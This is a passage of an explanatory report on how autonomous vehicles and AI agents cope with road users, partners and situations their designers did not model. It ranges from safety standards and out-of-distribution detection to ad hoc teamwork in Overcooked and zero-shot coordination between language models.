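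IEEE 2846 also has a narrow scope, which excludes errors in perception and prediction, according to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page. A bound on how sharply a cyclist can swerve therefore assumes that the car has already noticed the cyclist. An amendment of May 2026 added more situations and road users, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). The report lists eight companies with voting rights in the group, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, so developers who must make these assumptions also help decide which ones the standard lists.

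### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a pedestrian is standing *s* metres to the side of the car's path and could move at up to *u* metres per second (m/s). The car travels at speed *v*, takes *ρ* seconds to react and brakes at *b* m/s². One simple safety rule is that a car about to pass must be able to stop before the pedestrian could reach its path. Stopping takes *ρ* + *v*/*b* seconds and the pedestrian needs *s*/*u* seconds, so the highest safe speed is

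*v*ₘₐₓ = *b* × (*s*/*u* − *ρ*).

The table uses a distance of 3 m, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s². Braking harder than that is an emergency manoeuvre under a UN rule on automated lane keeping. Three of the pedestrian speeds come from studies that IEEE reviewed, and the 8.24 m/s figure comes from Aachen.

| Assumed top speed | Where the figure comes from | Time to cover 3 m | Highest safe speed for the car |
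|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | Fastest walk in a laboratory study | 1.67 s | 21 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s | Fastest jog in the same study | 0.75 s | 4.5 km/h |
| 8.24 m/s | Fastest of 1,464 crossings in Aachen | 0.36 s | None |
| 12.4 m/s | Fastest run in the reviewed studies | 0.24 s | None |

The last figure is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A car that assumed the pedestrian could run that fast could never pass, because the pedestrian could reach it before it began to brake. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, because a car can also be safe if it is far enough away to stop short of the pedestrian or has time to get past. The rule also assumes that the pedestrian reaches full speed instantly. The highest acceleration among the crossing pedestrians in Aachen was 6.45 m/s². At that rate, someone starting from rest needs almost a second to cover 3 m, however high their top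 speed, and the car could pass at about 8 km/h.

If the pedestrian stands only 1 m from the car's path, even the figure for walking would limit the car to 1 km/h. City traffic moves much faster because drivers assume that most people on the pavement will stay there. IEEE's scenario for driving alongside another road user also assumes that the road user "stays in its path". In 4,416 such cases in Aachen, no pedestrian moved sideways faster than about 0.22 m/s. If the car assumed that limit on sideways speed, it could pass at more than 70 km/h.

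Whether the car treats the person as walking alongside or about to cross changes the limit from 1 to over 70 km/h. The low sideways speed also partly reflects how Certad and colleagues chose their cases, because they counted people as walking alongside only if their path did not cross the car's. It is therefore not evidence that a person at the kerb will stay there. The car has to predict that, and the standard does not cover prediction errors.

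### What a formal specification can check

Shakeri turns the ODD into mathematics. An engineer first lists the attributes of the environment that matter, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and the set of values that each can take, *D*₁ to *D*ₙ. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all possible combinations:

OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ.

An ODD specification is a list of statements about these attributes, and the ODD is the set of combinations of values for which every statement is true. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, that no pedestrian is present and that the speed is below 60 km/h. A car travelling at 55 km/h on a motorway is therefore inside the ODD unless a pedestrian is present. To monitor the ODD, the car measures the current values and checks whether every statement is true.

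A car can check some of the three statements more easily than others. It can get its speed from its own instruments and the type of road from a map, but to check for pedestrians it relies on a detector that may miss them. Shakeri notes that a car may lack the sensors to detect some attributes, such as smoke, and leaves measurement errors to later work.

If a horse is on the motorway, the combination is still (motorway, no pedestrian, 55 km/h), because none of the three attributes covers horses. No specification built from these attributes can distinguish a motorway with a horse from one without. Shakeri also proposes a "permissive assumption", under which a specification that leaves out an attribute allows all its values. That would put a motorway with a horse on it formally within the ODD. The engineer could add "no horse is present", but would first have to think of horses, and then of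 everything else that might be on the road.

Specifying that every road user present must be a car, a lorry or a motorcycle does not ensure that a driverless car will recognise when another kind is present. A classifier with only those three labels would give one of them to a horse, and the car would wrongly judge that it was within its operating limits. Because no sensor directly detects that a road user is of an unlisted kind, the car has to infer this from indirect signs, such as a laser echo from something solid that matches no label well. It can therefore miss an unlisted road user or mistake a listed one for an unlisted one.

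Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, argue that the written operational design domain (ODD) may describe the wrong thing. People write it in terms such as "fog" and "pedestrian", but a learned model works on arrays of numbers, and different things may be difficult for it. Their example is a painting on the side of a building that a widely used image-recognition program labelled a bus. They expect more precise wording to "plug a few more holes" at best, and would rather probe the model to find out where it works. This is a position paper illustrated with one picture, and they are unsure how feasible the probing would be.

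### The long list and the heavy tail

The obvious response to the horse is to write a longer list. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) draws on the pair's work on driverless-vehicle projects to list things developers should consider, as the start of a public master list. The road users it lists include funeral processions, farm animals, endangered species, people who are drunk and people who attack the car. Other entries concern authority, such as civilians directing traffic. The list also included delivery robots, almost six years before the collision in Los Angeles.

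Koopman and Fratrik call their own list "almost certainly incomplete". Handling each item correctly on its own would also not be enough, because the items combine. For example, 50 kinds of road user, 10 behaviours, 20 combinations of road and weather, and 10 manoeuvres by the car (all invented figures) make 100,000 cases. A developer can reduce the number of cases by choosing a limited operational design domain (ODD), but only if the excluded cases don't occur within it.

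*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to safety standards that focus on specific, identified hazards and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. The human driver used to deal with hazards the engineers had not identified, and a driverless car has to deal with them itself.

Companies can also drive their cars, see what goes wrong and fix it. Koopman (2018) argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that this may never make a car safe enough if surprises have a "heavy tail", meaning that a large share of them come from kinds that are each very rare. Imagine two cities where a car meets 100 surprises per million kilometres. In one, they come from 10 kinds, each occurring 10 times per million kilometres. In the other, they come from 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million kilometres. Suppose the company fixes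 every kind perfectly after seeing it once. The probability that a kind with rate *r* has not appeared after *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*), so the expected rate of remaining surprises is the sum of *r* × e^(−*rn*) over all kinds.

| Distance driven | Remaining surprises per million km, 10 common kinds | Remaining surprises per million km, 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million km | Less than 0.01 | 99 |
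| 10 million km | Practically none | 90 |
| 100 million km | Practically none | 37 |

After a million kilometres, the company in the second city has made about 100 fixes and removed 1% of the problem.

These numbers are less discouraging for a large fleet. If 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November 2026 recalls, each drove 200 km a day, they would cover 100 million kilometres in under four months. But real traffic may include kinds of road user much rarer than those in the example, and new kinds keep appearing, as delivery robots did. The fleet's first encounter with each kind also has to happen in public traffic, and the example assumes that every fix works.

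Another reply is that a car can be careful around something without knowing what it is. A rule such as "slow down for anything solid that you cannot identify" works for a horse, an ostrich or a disco ball without naming them. If it handled 80% of each kind of surprise, the rate in the second city would fall from 100 to 20 per million kilometres before the company had seen any of them. Koopman similarly concludes that cars will have to handle novelty robustly and detect when they are facing a surprise.

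General caution has drawbacks, however. Koopman and Fratrik's list of likely false detections includes bouncing drink cans, dust clouds, falling leaves and steel joints in bridges, and a car that braked for all of them would be a hazard to the traffic behind it. Caution also doesn't help when the software confidently misclassifies something unfamiliar as something familiar, as with the painted bus. Nor does slowing down help the car determine whether the person waving it through a red light has the authority to do so. For cases like these, a company can use remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car but doesn't drive it. Koopman calls this the "unlikely hero" in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, but adds that the industry needs to get serious about how well it works.

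### What the rules required in late 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026. There are two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while the Global Technical Regulation takes effect only when a country writes it into domestic law, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The treaty gives them six months to object, so the regulation was probably not yet in force in early December.

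The rules require manufacturers to describe other road users as part of the ODD, but the system must also respond to kinds that are not described. The March 2026 draft, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. That wording would cover a horse on the road even if the manufacturer had not listed horses. The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Such a driver would normally slow down for something strange, so the standard implies some of the general caution described above.

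AUTOCRYPT says manufacturers must prevent deaths and injuries that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" within the operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer could hardly argue that a delivery robot was unforeseeable, because delivery robots have been on a published list since 2019, though it might make that argument about an unprecedented road user.

ISO 34503 gives the more detailed advice on leaving the ODD. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a car may meet, so it calls for fallback manoeuvres when the car reaches the boundary. It also calls for the car to forecast the boundary early enough to act. This is realistic for rain, which usually builds up over minutes, but not for a horse that comes round a bend without warning. The UN rules let some systems hand control back to a human, but if nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled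 state.

The UN rules contain few pass/fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Monitoring in service has the weakness Koopman described, because it can reveal only the kinds of surprise that have already happened to someone.

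UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first issued in 2020, is also built around a safety case. Developers must argue that the car will notice when it has left its ODD and respond safely, but they can choose the method. Koopman describes the standard's origins in the abstract of an *ICSE keynote* (2022) and argues that "brute force road testing" cannot ensure safety. In a safety case, a company must at least write down why it believes its cars can handle road users they have never encountered. An assessor can then challenge that reasoning, though nobody can test the car against every such road user.

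Regulators have not yet settled who counts as a road user. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI affects animals, proposed adding animals to the UN definition of "other road user". The proposal would require safety cases to allow for the less predictable behaviour of children and animals (GlobalAutoRegs). UN experts replied that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a July meeting. In June, UN expert groups also concluded that delivery robots might need a vehicle category in future (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

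## What theory says when the true occupant is missing from the model

The separation formula for robots and the speed rule for a car passing a pedestrian both guarantee that the machine will stop in time if people move no faster than a stated speed. Engineers call this **assume-guarantee reasoning**. They prove "if *A*, then *G*", where *A* is the assumption about the surroundings and *G* is the promised property of the agent. Such a proof gives no information about encounters in which *A* fails.

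### Proofs that begin with "if"

*ScenicProver* (2025), a paper on verifying systems with learned parts, calls the pair (*A*, *G*) a contract and counts a run as satisfying it if "*A* implies *G*" is true. In logic, an implication is true whenever its first half is false, so any run that breaks *A* satisfies the contract, even if it ends in a crash. Suppose a car makes 1,000 test runs, and another driver breaks *A* in 50 of them. If the car crashes in those 50 runs and no others, it satisfies its contract 100% of the time despite crashing in 5% of its runs. A contract score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often *A* held.

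Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate what engineers prove about a model from what is true of the deployed machine. If *m* is the model, *x* the data used to build it, *w* the real machine and *e* its real surroundings, then

(*m*, *x* satisfy *Ĝ*) and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* satisfy *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* satisfy *G*),

where *Ĝ* is the property that the engineers proved of the model. The assumption is the only link between the two halves. The team extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Researchers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated the ones about neural networks at all. The survey left out research on human interaction, so it is a poor guide to how often engineers write down what they assume about people.

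Engineers can also work backwards from *G*. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an autonomous aircraft that uses a neural network to see. It computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that still guarantees safety. This assumption allows every sequence of outputs that would keep the aircraft safe, so a runtime monitor can check the actual outputs against it. In principle, the same approach could find every occupant behaviour that a design can cope with, but the monitor would then depend on detecting the occupant correctly.

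### What worst-case design costs

In worst-case design, engineers weaken *A* until it covers anything an occupant could physically do. The guarantee holds for more occupants, but the agent must be more cautious with all of them. For instance, a car that assumed any pedestrian at the kerb might sprint into the road could never drive past one.

A merging car shows the cost in numbers (all invented). If the car moves into a queue of traffic and the other driver yields, it saves 10 seconds. If the driver doesn't yield, the car has to back off and loses 5 seconds. Waiting for a gap neither gains nor loses time. When the driver yields with probability *p*, moving in gains an average of

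10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 seconds,

so it is worthwhile if *p* is above one-third. A worst-case car picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which means it always waits. If the other drivers actually yield nine times out of ten, it gives up 8.5 seconds at every merge. To get those seconds back, the car has to learn what sort of driver it is dealing with.

### Certain and wrong

A common way to help an agent learn how another occupant behaves is to give it a list of **behaviour types**, which are candidate models of that behaviour. The agent starts with a probability for each type, updates the probabilities as it watches the occupant, and plans its actions accordingly. The update follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to the occupant's latest action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised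 Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses when this method works.

Suppose the merging car meets the same van every morning. It considers two types, a polite driver who yields with probability 0.9 and an assertive one who yields with probability 0.5, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The real driver yields with probability 0.2, and in 20 encounters yields 4 times. Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of "assertive" by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each yield multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After 16 refusals and 4 yields, the odds are

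5¹⁶ × (5/9)⁴ ≈ 14.5 billion to 1.

The car is now practically certain that the driver is assertive. It moves in every time, expecting to gain 2.5 seconds on average, but loses 2.

However, an assertive driver would rarely behave like this. The probability that someone who yields half the time would yield 4 times or fewer in 20 encounters is

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The table follows the same driver over a longer period, assuming that exactly one encounter in five ends in a yield.

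| Encounters | Yields | Odds for "assertive" over "polite" | Chance that an assertive driver yields so rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 350 to 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 2 | 120,000 to 1 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 14.5 billion to 1 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 8 | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1 | 0.009% |

The odds compare the two types only with each other, so they keep growing even though both types are wrong. As Albrecht and colleagues put it, such beliefs are "no measure of truth". A third type with a yield probability of 0.2 would have been favoured over "assertive" by 47 to 1 after 20 encounters, but the car had no such type. The last column is an absolute test because it compares one type with the data rather than with another type. It is also slower, giving only mild grounds for doubt after ten encounters, when the odds already strongly favour one type.

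A test like this can show that a type is wrong without showing what would be right. Its result also depends on what the designer chooses to count. A driver who yields at every second encounter would yield 10 times in 20 and pass the test, although a car that noticed the pattern could predict every move. Working versions therefore combine several measures.

### A grain of truth

The economists Kalai and Lehrer had already worked out, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), when this kind of learning succeeds among players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. Their 1990 working paper of the same title states the condition for two players. Each player's beliefs must contain a **grain of truth**, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent is using. If they do, both players eventually predict future play accurately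 and reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

Even if the merging car had given the 0.2 type a starting probability of one in a million, that type would typically have overtaken "assertive" after about 70 encounters. But a starting probability of zero would have stayed at zero, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

Instead of listing a few possible yield probabilities, a designer can allow any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely at the start. After 4 yields in 20 encounters, the car would then predict a yield with probability (4 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 23%, which is close to the truth. But this model assumes that the driver has one fixed probability and decides independently each time. It leaves out drivers who alternate and drivers who yield only to cars that edge forward.

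Albrecht and colleagues extended the prediction result to tasks in which the situation changes as the agents act, provided that each occupant keeps the same type throughout. Without that condition, the method can fail even if the list of types is complete. Suppose the types are "always yields" and "never yields", and the occupant switches between them at random. Once the agent has seen one yield and one refusal, it has ruled out both types, and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Adding up the probabilities over time instead of multiplying them avoids this, but it can leave the agent permanently unsure of the correct type. If the occupant always yields and the types are "always yields" and "yields half the time", the agent's beliefs settle at two-thirds and one-third, however long it watches.

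The condition is especially hard to meet when the other occupant is also a learning agent, because the first agent's list must then include agents as sophisticated as itself that are reasoning about it in turn. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of agents that meets this requirement by giving them all the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A follow-up, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), concedes that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, though it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The three companies whose cars blocked one another in Austin had no obvious shared basis of this kind.

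### When a wrong model is good enough

An agent can be wrong about an occupant and still act correctly. If a failed merge delayed the car by 15 seconds instead of 5, merging would be worthwhile only when the yield probability was above 0.6. The car would still estimate that probability at 0.5, so it would wait, which is also the right choice at the true probability of 0.2.

Albrecht and colleagues worked out the general conditions under which an agent can succeed when the true type is missing from its list. They did this by comparing the agent with one that knows the other occupants' true types. In one example, the agent succeeds once it chooses the same side as an occupant who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", each of which is wrong about half the time. But both types correctly predict right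 for the second move, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest. If its only type is "right, left, right, left", it chooses the wrong side every time and always expects to succeed on the next move. They call a list "critical" if it can trap the agent in this kind of loop.

They then proved four guarantees of increasing strength. The weakest is that if the fully informed agent has any chance of finishing the task, so does the agent with the list, provided that the list isn't critical and the agent chooses only actions from which it really could finish. The strongest is that both agents have the same probability of finishing within any given number of steps. This holds if there is a "probabilistic bisimulation" between them, which roughly means that one can sort the possible situations into groups so that both agents move between the groups with the same probabilities. Existing software can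 check for this.

But a designer has to know the occupants' true types to run the check. They could test a list against a hundred suspected behaviours, but not against one nobody had thought of. The theorems also assume the agent is rewarded only for finishing its task, so a merge that forces another driver to brake hard counts the same as a smooth one.

Adding a component that learns the occupant's behaviour from scratch can get the agent out of a loop, if the component is certain to learn the right behaviour eventually. But the agent may meet a particular driver only once, in which case a guarantee of eventual learning doesn't help.

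### Can a detector recognise every unknown?

If the list cannot be complete, a designer might want a detector that recognises when something is not on it. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a system can learn to do this from known inputs alone. It defines detection as learnable if, with enough training examples, some method gets as close as desired to the lowest error possible for its kind of model. The same method must do so for every unknown under consideration, and however common the unknowns are.

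Detecting unknown inputs is provably not learnable, generally, if they overlap with known ones. In the extreme case, the two look identical, as an approved bulk renaming of files and a ransomware attack might. Suppose a fraction *α* of inputs are unknown. A detector that accepts everything has an error rate of *α*, and one that rejects everything has an error rate of 1 − *α*, so rejecting everything is better only if *α* is above one-half. Because the training data contain no unknowns, they give no information about *α*, and no training method can make the right choice both when *α* is above one-half and when it is below.

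Even without overlap, detection can be impossible to learn, because the examples include some known inputs but don't show where the range of known inputs ends. Fang and colleagues found that, for common types of neural network, if a designer can assume nothing beyond the absence of overlap, detection is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice, because the number of possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits.

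Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by allowing any kind of model. They showed that for every training method there is some case in which known and unknown inputs don't overlap, yet the expected error is at least about *α*(1 − *α*), where *α* is the share of inputs that are unknown. If 10% of inputs are unknown, the error is at least about 9%, hardly better than the 10% from accepting every input. Infinitely many boundaries between known and unknown inputs fit any finite set of examples, and a detector that guards against all of them has to reject many ordinary inputs, a drawback similar to that of worst-case design.

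Both teams also found conditions under which detection can work. The easiest to picture is a gap, where every unknown input differs from every known one by more than some distance *τ*. A detector can then accept whatever lies within *τ* of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unknown, and it wrongly rejects fewer known inputs as the examples accumulate. Nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need unless the spread of the known inputs is also limited. A horse probably looks different enough from every vehicle for such a gap to exist, but there may be no gap between a police officer and someone dressed as one.

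Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved similar limits for a measure of how well a detector ranks known inputs as more familiar than unknown ones, regardless of its threshold. Choosing a better threshold would therefore not remove the problem.

Useful detectors are still possible under these theorems. "Not learnable" means that no method can always approach the best possible error, but the shortfall may be small. If only 1% of known inputs and 1% of unknown inputs look alike, a detector that rejects the ambiguous inputs and is otherwise perfect has an error at most one percentage point above the best possible. The limits also apply to worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well because real data are easier than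 the worst case.

A detector can also use information beyond a single input, such as the schedule of approved changes in the file-renaming case or a record of past encounters. One refusal to yield is normal for any driver, but 16 refusals in 20 encounters are strong evidence that the driver yields less than half the time.

### Why past encounters are not a fair sample

Many statistical guarantees assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. One example is conformal prediction, which sets error margins from earlier data. Li and colleagues note that its stated confidence can no longer be trusted once the distribution shifts. The shift can happen independently of the agent, as when delivery robots appeared on sidewalks, but an agent that interacts with others can also cause it.

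Suppose a company records 1,000 merges by a car that waits politely, and other drivers let it in 600 times. The 95% confidence interval for the yield rate is about 57% to 63%. The company then programs the car to push in. Some drivers find this annoying and close the gap, and the yield rate falls to 40%. The original estimate was correct, but only for the polite car. Recording 100,000 merges by that car would have narrowed the margin of error to about 0.3 percentage points either way, but the estimate still would not have applied to the car that pushes in.

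Albrecht and colleagues saw a related effect in simulations of 78 simple two-player games. Their agent had ten types to choose from, always including the true one, and often identified it within three to five rounds. Yet its starting beliefs could affect its payoffs thousands of rounds later. Different beliefs led to different opening moves, and opponents that were learning about the agent adapted to those moves. Correcting the beliefs afterwards did not undo this. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect and sometimes increased it.

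Some reactions are also permanent. In another of the team's examples, an occupant cooperates until the agent first fails to cooperate, then refuses to cooperate ever again with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. If the agent fails to cooperate once and the occupant stops cooperating for good, the odds favour the 0.5 type by 5 to 1. The odds stay there because both types would now keep refusing, and the agent can't repeat the experiment on this occupant.

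A company can collect new data after every software update, but other road users may need weeks to adjust to the new behaviour, and the next update may change their reactions again. A worst-case proof covers every behaviour that *A* allows, including any that occupants adopt only in response to the agent, so it does not need a fair sample.

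## Experiments with unfamiliar partners and opponents

On a road, the effects of a car's new software are hard to separate from other drivers' reactions to it. In a game or simulation, researchers can keep the agent unchanged, change only its partner or opponent, and replay the same situation hundreds of times. They can also test partners and opponents that would be too dangerous on a road.

Researchers call the cooperative version of the problem **ad hoc teamwork**. An agent has to work with a partner it has never met, with no chance to agree on a plan first. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the problem. Many later studies use the term "zero-shot coordination". *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reserves that term for an easier case, in which the partner was trained separately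 from the agent but by the same method.

### Private conventions in a shared kitchen

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put or use whatever is in front of it.

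The team trained one group of agents by **self-play**, in which an agent learns by trial and error with copies of itself. A second group learned together in a small population, and a third trained with a program that imitated recorded human players. The first two groups scored very well with partners trained the same way. The team then recruited 60 people online and gave each person one type of agent as a partner in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human imitator did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two.

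The self-play agents developed habits that only their copies shared. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. A human partner would start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for someone to deliver a soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would go round the same way, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Clockwise works as well as anticlockwise, so training didn't discourage the habit, and a high score with a copy couldn't reveal it.

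The self-play agents did less badly with real humans than with a simulated one. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them. A good team score can therefore mean that the human, not the agent, adapted.

Carroll and colleagues also argued that self-play should be safer in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In their example, an agent facing an opponent picks a move that earns 3 points against perfect play and 7 if the opponent blunders. With a partner, it picks a move that earns 8 points if the partner responds well and 1 if the partner blunders.

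### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, addressed the problem of private conventions by varying the training partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent untrained, half-trained and fully trained, which gave 96 partners of varying skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them. The new agent couldn't rely on one convention, because its partners did not all share it and, being frozen, would never learn it.

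In a study where 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the three rival types, including agents trained on human data. People also preferred the new agent, though their preference for it over the agents trained on human data was barely statistically significant. One participant said some partners seemed to get "stuck" until the participant moved out of their way.

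The agent did much better when its training included half-trained and untrained partners as well as experts. With a program standing in for a human, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with experts. With an untrained partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. This second comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the successful agent had trained with 32 partners of that kind.

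Adding more partners helped only up to a point.

| Separately trained partners | Soups delivered with the human stand-in |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 10.8 |

The levelling off may mean that 32 partners cover most of what a human cook might do, most of what this training procedure can produce, or most of what the stand-in does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared similar stand-ins with real players in three kitchens and found that the stand-ins did not cover the full range of human play.

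Tests with "unseen" software partners can be easier than they sound. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), the agent trained with 16 partners and then faced a separate group produced by the same procedure, so the range of behaviour was probably familiar to it.

### Varying the kitchen as well

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because habits tied to a particular layout would stop working. Jha and colleagues tried this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They also tested agents trained by older methods, including the one with 32 varied partners, in 100 new kitchens. Those agents scored zero, even though the recipe and rules were the same. They had apparently learned sequences such as "go to the third cell from the left" instead of how to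 make soup.

The agents trained across kitchens could cook in new layouts with new partners, even though each had trained only with itself. In a study with 80 people, they outscored agents trained with varied partners, even though only those other agents had trained in the kitchens used. Agents trained with another specialised method scored higher in those kitchens, but people rated the agents trained across kitchens as better partners and collided with them less. Extra training in one kitchen raised these agents' scores there with other software agents, but lowered their scores in other kitchens.

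However, varied surroundings do not always get rid of private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents have to meet at either of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse when the partner was also new, scoring about half as much as agents trained with both varied positions and varied partners.

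Jha and colleagues had little success combining the two kinds of variety in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. Without the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar software partners fell. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, the full method beat five others, including those of Strouse and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues.

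The resulting agent adjusted to its partner's ability. In one situation with two pots, it put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner was an expert who would help fill it. With a poorly trained partner, it went to the other pot, where one more onion would complete a soup. Zhang and colleagues don't fully understand how the prediction task helps. The agent seems to track a partner's general skill more than its specific intentions.

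They also measured how differently the training partners behaved in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. One rival method scored 0.43 and theirs only 0.30, yet their agent worked better with people. The methods differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that a high diversity score is not good evidence that an agent can handle strangers.

By late 2026, an agent could cook with an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar kitchen, although the partner still followed the same recipe and had the same six actions.

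### Language models that have never met

Large language models learn from so much human writing that two of them might share conventions without ever practising together. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by switching on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a very small reward.

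Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the two players read the light in the same way with probability *q*, signalling earns an average of

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 points,

which is more than 5 only if *q* is above three-quarters. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either code agree half the time and average zero. They should pay for the wall.

Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better, then chose "light on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "natural" and guessed a dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, although its copies had no consistent code to rely on.

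Stronger models were not reliably better. The small model Qwen3-14B usually chose the safe option, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Both are older than the best models of December 2026, but these mixed results give little reason to assume newer models have solved the problem.

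Shared meanings help in some games. Hayler and colleagues found that language models matched human players in a game of hints and guesses where the connection between hint and answer made sense. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied choices that stand out to everyone, such as a famous landmark when two people have to meet but haven't agreed on a place. They report "striking coordination capabilities, as well as social limitations", and caution against assuming that the models share people's cultural background. Partners can also reason about each other to different depths, as when one simply acts while the other tries to anticipate their partner's plan. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that such mismatches significantly affect coordination, and describes an agent that adjusts its depth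 of reasoning to its partner's.

Hayler and colleagues' remedy was a short written rule telling both players to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. With this rule, the models consistently paid to remove the wall. Failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the rule made the models too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played.

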